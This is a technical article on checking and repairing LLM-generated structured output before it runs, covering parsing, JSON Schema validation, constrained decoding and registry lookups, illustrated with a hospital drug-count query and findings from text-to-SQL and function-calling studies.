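# Validating and repairing LLM-generated structured output before execution

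## What the guard receives and what it checks against

A large language model can turn a plain-language question into something a database will act on, usually a query in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as producing a query that reflects the user's intent and returns the right results when it runs. The survey also describes how a database administrator does this by hand, by reading the question, finding the tables, columns and stored values it refers to, and then writing the query. A model returns the result of all these steps as one piece of text, which can look normal even when one of the steps went wrong.

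The model emits a request in an agreed format, and the application's own code runs the database query. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The request is *structured output*, meaning output in a form that a program can parse, such as a JSON record (a list of named fields with values), a function call or an SQL query. Before the query runs, the application can pass this output through a *guard*, a layer of ordinary code that checks it and sometimes corrects it. The database then executes whatever the guard lets through.

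*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers and technical resources, describes a standard pipeline of the same shape, in which a failed check sends the query to a repair step. The check can be very simple. *An Advanced AI-Driven Database System* (Tedeschi, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives one line of Python that tests whether every expected table name occurs somewhere in the query text. It would pass a query that uses all the expected tables plus an invented one, or a query that adds up the wrong column. To do better, a guard needs a fuller account of what the database contains and what users may do with it.

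### A request, a record and a registry

Suppose that a member of a hospital's staff types this question late in 2026:

> How many patients on the cardiac ward were given prednisolone since March?

The model returns a record with four fields:

```json
{
  "measure": "patient_count",
  "ward": "W12",
  "drug": "D202",
  "from": "2026-03-01"
}
```

The hospital's system keeps a list of its wards and drugs:

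| Kind | Code | Name | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ward | W12 | Cardiology | |
| ward | W14 | Cardiac Surgery | |
| drug | D100 | paracetamol | acetaminophen |
| drug | D201 | prednisone | |
| drug | D202 | prednisolone | |

These rows belong to the *registry*, the system's record of what exists and what is allowed: tables, columns, entities, codes, aliases, value ranges and permitted actions. The codes in the second column are *canonical codes*, each of which is the single identifier the system uses for something that people may call by several names.

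The rows make it easy to pick the wrong drug or the wrong ward. Prednisone and prednisolone are different drugs whose names differ by two letters. No ward is named "cardiac ward". W14 shares a word with the request, but W12 is perhaps what most people would mean, and nothing in the registry shows which is intended.

The guard also needs a *schema*, which describes the fields an output must have, their types and their allowed values. (The term "database schema" refers instead to the tables and columns of a database.) The schema for the hospital record requires exactly four fields. The measure must be either `patient_count` or `patient_list`, the ward and the drug must be text, and `from` must be a date. The schema doesn't list the hospital's wards or drugs, so a record can fit it and still name a ward that the hospital does not have.

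A designer can move that boundary by copying part of the registry into the schema. If the schema lists W12 and W14 as the only allowed values for the ward field, the model provider can enforce the choice during generation. OpenAI, for example, offers a mode in which the model cannot leave out a required field or invent a value outside such a list. This is easy for two wards but looks much less practical for the 97,584-entry table of diagnosis codes behind *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of patient records. There, the model's suggested diagnosis code is only a candidate until an ordinary program has looked it up.

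*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system in which fixed code looks up the terms of the question, then builds a new schema whose lists contain only the options it found. The system still reviews the finished plan, because a plan can use only listed options and leave out part of what the user wanted.

Company registries hold much more than names and codes. Many take the form of a *semantic layer*, which Dave and colleagues describe as a formal mapping between the terms people use and the physical tables. It holds synonyms, the approved formula for each business measure, and the permitted ways of joining tables. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes a system in which each entry pairs a readable name and description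 with the exact column expression behind it, and a separate file declares every allowed join. Ai's registry also records the role that connects two things. For example, the same table can link a person to an insurance policy as its holder or as the agent who sold it, and a query that confuses the two still runs without an error.

Dave and colleagues relay figures from LinkedIn's production system on the effect of a richer registry. When its engineers moved from the bare database schema to a full registry with descriptions, past queries and business terms, correct or nearly correct answers rose from about 9% to about 48%, and the rate of references to nonexistent tables or columns fell from about 23% to about 1%. The model also received the registry as input before generating its answers, so checking can account for only part of the gain.

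### Two designs

In the hospital example the model never writes SQL. It fills in a small record, and fixed code puts the values into a query that a programmer wrote beforehand:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM administrations
WHERE ward_code = :ward
  AND drug_code = :drug
  AND given_on >= :from;
```

In *CohortFlow*, Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026) built a close real counterpart. A clinician describes a group of patients, a model turns the description into a typed record, and code looks up each condition, laboratory test and drug in the dictionaries of MIMIC-IV, a hospital records dataset. Fixed operators then build the SQL. In their trial of this last stage, all 13 records ran successfully, but they had prepared those records by hand, so the trial did not test the model.

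The other common design lets the model write the SQL itself. For the same request it might produce this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM administrations
WHERE ward_code = 'W12'
  AND drug_code = 'D202'
  AND given_on >= '2026-03-01';
```

The table and columns exist, the codes are right, and the query runs, but it counts doses instead of patients, so a patient who received prednisolone on ten days adds ten to the total. The record design prevents this error because the template contains `COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)`, which the model cannot change.

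So the choice of design largely determines the guard's workload. The guard has only four values to check in a record, but it must parse free SQL and examine the whole query. For example, the guard in *GROUND* (2026), a system that answers questions about dealers' repair orders, checks that every table and column exists, that the query uses the approved formula for the measure, that each join is approved, and that counts run over distinct orders rather than order lines (the dose error again). It also checks that the required filters and the user's own access restriction are in place, and that the query will not scan far more data than the question needs. Someone has to write and maintain a rule for each check.

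A fair comparison of the two designs is hard to find. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its tests, GPT-5-mini answered the 1,034 development questions of Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, ten times each. When the model wrote SQL directly, 74.2% of its answers were correct. When it filled in a JSON record, which a fixed program then compiled into SQL, 78.5% were correct, a modest gain of 4.3 percentage points.

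Ai reports a much larger gain. On 38 questions about an insurance database, each asked three times, a system that only let the model pick from listed options was right on all three runs for 37 questions, against 21 for a model that wrote SQL from the table definitions. Across the 114 runs, the SQL-writing model returned 29 answers that executed but were wrong, while the restricted system returned none and refused once. But the restricted system also had a hand-built registry that the SQL-writing model lacked, Ai developed it while looking at the benchmark's questions, and six questions were dropped after the results were in. With all 44 questions counted, the score was 38 against 22. Together with Zhou and colleagues' result, this suggests that much of Ai's gain came from the registry and less from the record format, though Ai notes that the experiment cannot separate the two.

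The record design limits which requests can be expressed. The hospital record has no field for age, so it cannot express "patients over 70", even if the model interprets the phrase correctly. dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, acknowledges that its own product can likewise answer only questions about what somebody has modelled. Ai notes that in the company's published test on a version of the same insurance data, the layer scored 72.7% overall against 64.5% for direct SQL, and the questions it missed were outside the modelled scope.

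Kim and colleagues combine structured records with free SQL. Their model fills in small records (measures, filters, groupings), which fixed code turns into SQL. The model then sees that SQL and writes the final query from those pieces, adding the nested or windowed parts that the record format leaves out. This approach got 515 of 547 tasks right on an enterprise benchmark. However, the guard must again inspect free SQL, since the fixed code's guarantees cover only the pieces.

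### Six questions, in order

Whichever design is in use, a guard's checks answer up to six questions. Each row below shows the hospital record failing one of them.

| Question | Failing version | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse? | `{"measure": "patient_count", "ward": "W1` | The text breaks off, so no program can read it. |
| Does it fit the schema? | `{"measure": "patient_count", "ward": "W12", "drug": "D202"}` | The required field `from` is missing. |
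| Do the named things exist? | `"ward": "W13"` | The registry has no such ward. |
| Are the values canonical? | `"drug": "prednisolone"` | The drug exists, but the database stores it as D202. |
| Is the action permitted? | `"measure": "patient_list"` | This user may count patients but not see who they are. |
| Does it match the request? | `"drug": "D201"` | That is prednisone. The user asked about prednisolone. |

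The order of the checks follows mostly from logic. A guard has to read a record before it can look up the ward named in it, and it has to know which item the record refers to before it can reliably judge whether the user may see that item. Only the permission check can be partly done earlier. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, screens the request for prohibited actions before calling the model, so that a malicious instruction never reaches it.

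The early checks take little compute, and current models seldom fail them. Constrained decoding prevents most of the remaining failures by blocking schema-breaking text during generation, although OpenAI warns that a response can still be cut off at the length limit or be a refusal.

The fourth failure is more serious than it looks. If the guard lets the word "prednisolone" through, the database compares it with a column of codes, finds no match and returns zero patients without an error message. Zero is a believable answer, and somebody may act on it.

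The last question can't be answered from the schema or the registry, because neither contains the user's request. D201 is a real drug in canonical form, and the user is allowed to count the patients who took it, so the record passes all five earlier checks even though the user asked for something else. This is a *semantic error*, an output that is valid and executable but does not do what the user asked. In Zhou and colleagues' pipeline, 99.8% of the model's attempts were valid JSON, 97.1% compiled into SQL and 95.9% executed, but only 78.5% gave the right answer. About 4% of attempts therefore failed visibly, while about 17% ran and gave a wrong answer.

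Sometimes the request itself is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Labor Day in 2023", which is 4 September in the United States and 1 May in China. "The cardiac ward" is ambiguous in the same way, so a record containing W14 might be exactly what the user meant.

### Four verdicts

After its checks, the guard can *accept* the output and pass it on unchanged. It can *correct* the output by a fixed rule, for example by replacing "prednisolone" with D202. It can *send back* the output to the model with an error message. This suits the record without a start date, because the model can reread the request to find the date. Or it can *refuse* to execute the output, as it should when a user without the necessary rights asks for a list of patients.

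Software libraries for this work offer similar options, with a few additions. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists the actions a developer can attach to a failed check: fix the value in code, ask the model again, withhold the output, or raise an exception for the application to handle. A combined option fixes the value, checks it again, and asks the model again only if the second check fails. Another option logs the failure and continues, in effect accepting the output.

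The library's "filter" action deletes the field that failed and returns the rest. That may be harmless in a product description, but it can be risky in the hospital record. If the guard drops a drug field that failed its check, and the downstream code treats a missing drug as no restriction, the query counts every patient who received any drug on the ward since March. The user sees an ordinary number, with no sign that the drug restriction is missing.

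Lee distinguishes three forms of refusal. The system asks the user a question when a phrase fits two defined measures, abstains when the database cannot supply the answer, and refuses outright when the request is forbidden. Nothing runs in any of these cases, but each needs a different message to the user. Someone who asked about "the cardiac ward" can pick between Cardiology and Cardiac Surgery if the system offers both, but would have to guess what went wrong if it returned only an error message.

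## Checking the form of the output

The guard first checks whether the output parses and whether it fits the schema. Neither check depends on what the registry holds, so the same code can serve almost any application. Code can clean up and test the text after the model has written it, or the model provider can block invalid text while the model is still writing. Blocking has become common, but the guard still has to test the output, and researchers disagree about whether blocking makes the answers worse.

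### From text to a parsed record

A model asked for the hospital record might return this:

```text
Here is the record you asked for:

{'measure': 'patient_count', 'ward': 'W12', 'drug': 'D202',
 'from': '2026-03-01',}

Let me know if you need anything else.
```

Every value is right, but a strict JSON parser rejects the text because of the sentences around the record, the single quotes, and the comma before the closing brace. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) describes a clean-up program for such cases. It strips code fences (the marks around a block of code in formatted text) and finds the most plausible stretch of JSON by matching brackets. It then repairs stray commas, wrong quotes and unescaped characters, matches field names regardless of capitals, standardises units, and fills any missing field with `null`, which means "no value" in JSON.

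Kotte tried this on 37,346 short descriptions of photographs, from which six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had to extract details such as the lens and shutter speed. The best model's F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong values, rose from 0.685 to 0.745. Weaker models gained more, with Qwen-7B rising from 0.421 to 0.588. Most failures were trivial, with code fences making up 35–45% and surrounding prose another 20–30%. Malformed JSON made up only 5–10%. The gain slightly overstates the effect of form repair, because the repair step also standardised units, which changes values. Kotte's full system reached 0.890 by adding a small trained classifier that chose among the six models' answers.

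Syntax errors become more common in long outputs. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) had six leading commercial models of early 2026 fill in JSON records from 35 PDF documents. Of 210 attempts, 103 failed to produce valid output, 31 of them because of a trailing comma. Twenty of those 31 came from a single 369-field schema for company financial reports. A fixed rule can delete a trailing comma without changing any value, although some of the repaired records might still have failed schema validation.

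Truncated text needs more care because repairing it can produce a wrong value. If the output stops at `{"measure": "patient_count", "ward": "W1`, a program can add the missing quote and brace to make it parse, but the record will then name W1 when the model was probably about to write W12 or W14. A program can also end up with the wrong values when the text contains two JSON objects, perhaps a draft and its correction, and it has to pick one. Python's standard JSON parser accepts `{"drug": "D201", "drug": "D202"}` and keeps the last value without warning. A cautious guard repairs only punctuation, and sends the output back when a repair would mean choosing or completing a value.

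A parsing failure is easy to miss if the application falls back silently instead of crashing. *BatchDAG* (Walia, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns a question about company data into a plan of database queries and searches. At first the model wrapped its plans in code fences, the parser failed, and the system silently fell back to a single-step plan. Walia fixed this by switching on the provider's structured mode, which then wrapped every list in an extra object that the code had to unwrap.

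### Validating against a schema

Schema validation starts once the text has parsed. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing JSON records in JSON itself. The schema below covers the hospital record and adds an optional fifth field, `min_doses`, for questions about patients who received a drug at least a certain number of times.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
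    "measure": { "enum": ["patient_count", "patient_list"] },
    "ward": { "type": "string" },
    "drug": { "type": "string" },
    "from": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "min_doses": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100 }
  },
  "required": ["measure", "ward", "drug", "from"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` line lists the only values that `measure` may take, and `additionalProperties: false` bans any field that the schema doesn't mention. Suppose that the model returns this:

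```json
{
  "measure": "count",
  "ward": 12,
  "drug": "D202",
  "min_doses": 0,
  "min_age": 70
}
```

A validator can report all five faults at once: `count` is not an allowed measure, the ward is a number instead of text, `from` is missing, `min_doses` is below 1, and `min_age` is unknown. Many validators ignore the `format` line unless the developer turns on format checking, so they would accept "March" as a date. A pattern that requires four digits, two digits and two digits would reject "March" but still accept impossible dates such as 2026-13-45.

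Many outputs that parse can still fail to fit the schema. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype in which a model read the log of an industrial work shift and wrote the whole JSON summary for the next crew. Every output parsed, but none had content in every required section. Some sections lacked their subfields, and others held empty lists.

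The engineers then went through the output fields and found that more than half, including timestamps and severity levels, had values that were already in the log. They had ordinary code copy those fields and left the model only the decisions that needed interpretation, such as which section a log entry belonged in. Compliance rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so the engineers made the code write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. That raised compliance to 73%, and further fixes of the same kind raised it to 100%. The test used only 15 synthetic logs, and the final score shows only that every section had content, not that the model had classified the entries correctly.

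#### Converting types

A model may output the right value with the wrong type, such as the text `"3"` instead of the number 3 for `min_doses`. *Type coercion* converts such a value to the type the schema requires. Pydantic, a widely used Python validation library, does this by default. The conversion is safe for `"3"` because the text can be read as only one number.

Other conversions involve a guess. "1,500" means fifteen hundred in Britain and one and a half in Germany, and "03/04/2026" could be 3 April or 4 March. A patient number such as "00417" loses its leading zeros when code converts it to an integer, and may then match the wrong patient or none. Python's `bool()` turns the text "false" into true because it treats any non-empty text as true. So a guard needs a short list of allowed conversions for each field, and should treat any other mismatch as a type error.

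#### Unknown fields

A guard can drop a field that the schema doesn't list, or it can reject the whole record. The planning model in BatchDAG often invented settings such as `output_mode` and `max_tokens`, and instead of rewriting the prompt each time, Walia added a filter that strips anything the system does not define. Of the 258 plans the model completed in a test, 255 were valid, and the other three named columns that did not exist, an error for the registry check to catch. "Valid" here means that a plan can run, so the count doesn't show whether any of the stripped fields carried part of the user's request.

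Dropping unknown fields is riskier in the hospital record, because losing `min_age` widens the count without warning, just as losing the drug field would. If the model misspells `min_doses` as `min_dose` and the guard drops it, the limit on doses is also lost, and no missing-field error follows because `min_doses` is optional. A reasonable compromise is to drop only fields on a list of known harmless extras, such as `max_tokens`, and reject the record for any other unknown field.

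### Blocking invalid tokens

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs the model picks one. *Constrained decoding* adds a step before the pick. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

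```text
new probability = old probability / Z    if the schema permits the token
new probability = 0                      otherwise
```

Z is the sum of the old probabilities of the permitted tokens. Suppose the model has written `{"measure": "patient_` and gives "count" a probability of 0.60, "total" 0.30 and "list" 0.10. The schema permits only "count" and "list", so Z is 0.70. Dividing by Z raises the probability of "count" to about 0.86 and that of "list" to about 0.14.

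The example also shows a drawback. The constraint eliminates validation failures, which would have been 30% of outputs and which the guard could have sent back. The share of correct outputs rises from 60% to 86%, but the share that are valid but wrong also rises, from 10% to 14%. The constraint doesn't affect whether the model chooses drug code D201 or D202, because the schema accepts any text in that field.

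Constrained decoding usually adds little time, though this depends on the software. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed two open-source libraries that compile a schema into rules for masking tokens. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema. Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model, and took 19.5 seconds in the worst case. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that constrained decoding slowed generation by roughly 5% to 21% on two models with 8 billion parameters.

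#### Why the guard still validates

Commercial providers offer constrained decoding as a service, but each supports only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI and Anthropic differ on several features that the hospital schema uses or might use:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric range, such as 1 to 100 | supported | not supported |
| Optional field | not supported, but a required field may be `null` | at most 24 in one request |
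| Unknown fields | the schema must ban them | the schema must ban them |
| List of allowed values | at most 1,000 values in a schema | capitals may differ from the list |

OpenAI and Anthropic would both reject the hospital schema as it stands, OpenAI because `min_doses` is optional and Anthropic because it has a range. Anthropic's client libraries can rewrite such a schema into one the service accepts, but the range then no longer limits what the model writes. A record with `"min_doses": 0` could come back, and the guard would catch it only by validating the record against its own full schema. OpenAI's limit of 1,000 listed values is also too low for a schema to include all the diagnosis codes of *Synthetic Hospital*.

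Anthropic's documentation also warns developers not to put patient information into field names or lists of allowed values. The company stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours, separately from the messages and without the same protection for health data.

Cut-off responses and refusals can also fail to match the schema. Anthropic's API returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful response, so the guard has to check the stop reason before parsing the output. It should never pass a cut-off response to the syntax repair program.

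Constrained decoding makes it harder to notice when a request needs a field the schema lacks. Under the providers' rules, the model cannot write `min_age`, so it may leave out the age limit and return a valid record with no unknown field for the guard to detect. OpenAI warns that a model that must fill in a schema may also make up values when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. For the hospital record, a designer could add a text field in which the model lists any part of the request that the other fields cannot express.

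### What enforcement repairs

Chavan tested five open-weight models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, which included generating JSON, calling functions and extracting data from receipts and business cards. Each model did every task three times, once without constraints and once with each of the two libraries. Without constraints, four of the models produced schema-valid output on 78.6% to 92.9% of the tasks, and the fifth, Qwen3-4B, had no failures. With constraints, all five reached 100%. These percentages are imprecise because each model did only 14 tasks, and there were only eight invalid outputs in total.

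The values improved too. With XGrammar, the smallest Llama model's content score rose from 0.771 to 0.986. The clearest case was a receipt for which two models wrote prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`. The constraint forced the output to be a number, and the number was correct. A coercion rule could have converted at least the plain `"4.98"` to a number after generation.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without constraints. The output was still valid because the schema required only at least one call. A stricter schema could have required two, but that might not have helped much. The smallest Llama model made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

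Verma reports the same limit on a larger scale, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Constraints raised the share of well-formed calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote well-formed calls every time, and their accuracy, about 55%, did not change. When no available function suited the request, Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46.0%. Schema validation does not stop these needless calls, because they can be well-formed.

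### Does enforcement lower accuracy?

Chavan's scores rose under constraints, but other studies report losses. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that small models produced more valid outputs but fewer correct answers when constrained. Ferguson and colleagues got fewer valid outputs when they used the providers' own structured modes. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, compared plain JSON, constrained JSON and a more compact format, and found that one large model's first-attempt accuracy fell by more than half under constraints.

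| Study | Models | Required output | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | 5 open, 0.6–4 billion parameters | 14 tasks, from simple objects to nested ones | content score 0.77–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 (XGrammar) |
| Ray, main test | 3 open, 0.5–1.7 billion | a minimal record holding only the answer | 19.7% right | 11.0% right |
| Ray, calendar test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | one function call with six arguments | 91.5% right | 48.0% right |
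| Ferguson and colleagues | 6 commercial | five schemas with 12 to 369 fields | 51% valid | 37% valid |
| Matveev | 21 open | four small business documents | about 71% right at first attempt | about 70% |

Most of the drop that Ferguson and colleagues saw came from one résumé schema, which all three providers refused to accept. It accounted for 26 of the 30 valid outputs lost as the total fell from 107 to 77. Those losses reflect a limit of the services and are little evidence of how constraints affect a model's answers. On the schemas that the providers did accept, constraints improved some results and worsened others. GPT-5 got 86.9% of the fields in credit agreements right without constraints and 70.0% with them. On research papers, whose long citation lists make for very long outputs, constraints raised accuracy from 0% to 32.3% for GPT-5 and from 6.2% to 51.0% for GPT-5.2. No model succeeded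 on the schema with 369 fields, with or without constraints.

Matveev's averages hardly differ between constrained and unconstrained runs, and the headline results are the extremes: Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt score fell from 92.5% to 35.0% with constraints, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 0% to 75%. Each model produced only four documents, over ten nearly identical runs, so a change on one document can move its score by 25 points. The constrained runs also used a setting that normally guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema.

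There is a mathematical argument that constraints should not hurt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, take the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning as fixed. The probability that the model writes the right answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Constrained decoding divides each of these by its own Z, which is never more than one:

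```text
P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

The result can't be smaller than the original if the schema permits the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and letter puzzles with one or two JSON fields. When both methods used the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation.

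The proof assumes that the reasoning has already happened, and Ray's main test breaks that assumption. The schema had room only for the answer, so the model had to give it without any working. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% when Ray merely asked for JSON to 5.3% when the schema was enforced. But without enforcement, only 3.3% of the outputs were both right and valid, so nearly all the right answers broke the schema. Across all the tasks, enforcing the schema barely changed the share of outputs that were right and valid, from 12.0% to 11.0%, but it raised the share that were valid and wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. A check of form alone would have caught many of the errors when Ray merely asked for JSON, but almost none once the schema was enforced.

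In a smaller test, Ray let four small models solve the problem in free text first and put the answer into JSON in a separate step. They got 40.7% right, against 26.8% with the answer-only schema.

The calendar result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to write a function call that scheduled a meeting, and its calls fitted the schema every time even without constraints. Constraints should have had nothing to block, yet adding them lowered accuracy by 43.5 points. All 104 wrong calls had the wrong duration, for example 180 minutes instead of 30. Such uniform errors look to me more like a quirk of one decoder or prompt than a general loss of ability, though Ray's experiment does not isolate the cause.

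Two studies measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately, and they disagree about which reduces accuracy more. In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick report average accuracy of 61.5% for free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came with the request. Of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, only three showed a loss from enforcement alone. In Verma's test on 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by less than six points in either direction, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

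Such figures are easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27% in free text on problems where it normally scores about 92%, because its long reasoning hit the length limit before it reached an answer. Large losses from enforcement alone seem to be uncommon. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But Verma's Llama result shows that such losses do occur, and a developer can find out whether the chosen model is affected only by running the same requests through it with and without constraints.

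Commercial models appear safer in this respect. *Capacity, Not Format* also reports that most of the closed models in Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick's tests lost little or nothing, possibly because many of them can reason before they answer. Anthropic, for instance, applies the schema only to the final response, not to the model's thinking. Researchers have often added a "reason" field to the schema to let a model think, but with Anthropic's models, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal.

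Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, from constraints that ruled out wrong values as well as bad syntax. When a puzzle asked for the last letters of four names, for example, the schema required exactly four letters. A list of ward codes in the hospital schema would work the same way, if the list is complete. If the hospital opens ward W15 and nobody adds it to the schema, the constraint forces the model to name another ward, which then passes validation.

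## Checking names and codes against the registry

Once an output fits its schema, the guard runs the *registry check*, which tests whether the names and codes in the output exist in the registry and whether they may be used together as the output combines them. Most of this is simple lookup, but the guard has to look in the right place, and the registry has to be correct.

### Format, existence and use

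A programmer who calls a code "valid" could mean that it has the right format, that it exists in the registry, or that a particular field accepts it. Suppose that every code in the hospital's registry is a capital letter followed by two or three digits, and that the model puts one of these values in the drug field:

| Value | Right format? | Exists? | Allowed in the drug field? |
|---|---|---|---|
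| `D2O2` | no | – | – |
| `D203` | yes | no | – |
| `W12` | yes | yes | no |
| `D202` | yes | yes | yes |

`D2O2` contains the letter O instead of a zero. `D203` looks right, but no drug has that code. `W12` is a real code, but it stands for the cardiology ward.

A stricter pattern that requires an initial D would catch `W12`, but only because this hospital starts all its drug codes with D. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms, uses plain numbers for drugs, diseases and places, and SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* warns that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its number. If the hospital used SNOMED CT, a model could put 309907008 in the drug field. That number is well formed and real, but *PCC*, a specification for paramedics' care summaries, lists it as the code for a cardiac intensive care unit. Catching this mistake requires checking that the code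 is one the drug field accepts.

HL7, the organisation behind the health-record standard FHIR, defines such a test as a standard operation. A program sends a code, the vocabulary it comes from and the list of codes that the field accepts. It gets back true or false, with an error message if false. These lists can be narrow. The admission-type field in OpenHIE's *COVID19 Case Reporting* (2023) accepts only three SNOMED CT codes, for a ward, an intensive care unit and a high-dependency unit. It would reject the code for a cardiac intensive care unit, even though patients stay in those too.

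The operation can also compare a code with a name. In an example from HL7's draft of the next version, a program sends the laboratory code 1963-8 with the name "test", and the server rejects the pair because the code stands for a bicarbonate measurement. A guard can make the same check if the model writes the drug's name next to its code. It would then reject `D201` with the name "prednisolone", because `D201` is prednisone.

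### Looking up a record

Suppose that the hospital adds a field for the daily dose, and the model returns this:

```json
{
  "measure": "patient_count",
  "ward": "W12",
  "drug": "D202",
  "from": "2026-03-01",
  "min_daily_dose": { "value": 0.04, "unit": "g" }
}
```

The guard can check it in five steps:

1. Entity: it looks up W12 and D202 and finds a row for each.
2. Type: it confirms that W12 is a ward and D202 a drug, as the fields require.
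3. Action: it confirms that the system can count patients by ward and drug. (Whether this user may do so is a separate question.)
4. Unit: it finds that the hospital records prednisolone in milligrams, and converts 0.04 g to 40 mg.
5. Range: it compares 40 mg with the limits for prednisolone, which in this registry are 1 and 100 mg a day.

The guard has to convert the unit before it checks the range. Otherwise, it would reject a dose of 0.04 g as too small and accept 40 g as if it were 40 mg. The limits also differ from drug to drug, which makes them awkward to put in a schema.

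*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applies this kind of check to riskier output. Its model proposes new settings for a MySQL or PostgreSQL database and its operating system, based on how the database is running. A bad value can stop the database from starting. Before any change takes effect, a fixed-rule validator checks whether the system supports that type of action at the current stage. It looks up each setting, converts the value to the expected type and unit, and compares it with the allowed options, the permitted range and the machine's hardware. It then checks for protected or dangerous settings and known conflicts, and finally checks the model's statement about whether the change needs a restart. If anything fails, the model receives the list of failures and revises its proposal.

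Yang and colleagues describe two rejections. In one, the model proposed an operating-system setting, `kernel.sched_migration_cost_ns`, that the machine did not support. In the other, it proposed a real MySQL setting with a permitted value, `transaction_isolation=READ-COMMITTED`. That setting would have changed the rules for the benchmark's transactions, so the speed measurements would no longer have been comparable. The check took less than 0.01 seconds and saved about 90 seconds of applying, testing and undoing the change.

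A third proposal passed the validator and then stopped PostgreSQL from restarting. It set `wal_level=minimal`, which reduces what the database writes to its log, while another setting still had the database sending that log to other servers. A separate recovery program restored the old value. Yang and colleagues present this as a failure that appeared only at execution, but their introduction gives the same pair of settings as a known conflict, so a rule written for that conflict could have caught it. They don't report how many proposals the validator rejected or how many of those rejections were mistaken.

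### Resolving names in SQL

A column name in SQL means something only in relation to a table. Suppose that the hospital's database has three tables:

```text
administrations (patient_id, ward_code, drug_code, given_on)
wards           (ward_code, ward_name)
drugs           (drug_code, drug_name)
```

The model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.patient_id)
FROM administrations a
JOIN wards w ON w.ward_code = a.ward_code
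WHERE w.ward_name = 'Cardiology'
  AND a.drug_name = 'prednisolone'
  AND a.given_on >= '2026-03-01';
```

The query looks for `drug_name` in `administrations`, but that column belongs to `drugs`. A guard that checked names against a single list of all the database's tables and columns would pass the query, because every name in it is on that list.

To find the error, the guard first parses the query into a *syntax tree*, which identifies each word as a table, column, value or keyword. It uses the `FROM` and `JOIN` parts of the tree to match the aliases `a` and `w` to `administrations` and `wards`, and confirms that both tables exist. It then looks up each column in its table and finds no `drug_name` in `administrations`. If a column has no alias, the guard searches every table in the query. It accepts the column if exactly one table contains it. If none does, the column is unknown, and if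 more than one does, the column is ambiguous, as `ward_code` without an alias would be here.

Text-to-SQL systems often attach a real column to the wrong table. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the mistakes of four systems that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, including 316 errors in table and column names. Of these, 176 attached a real column to the wrong table, 67 used a name that did not exist, 57 were ambiguous, and 16 used an original name after the query had replaced it with an alias. When one of the systems switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, its name errors on BIRD, a difficult text-to-SQL benchmark, fell from 79 to 15. Both models date from 2024, so current ones probably make fewer still.

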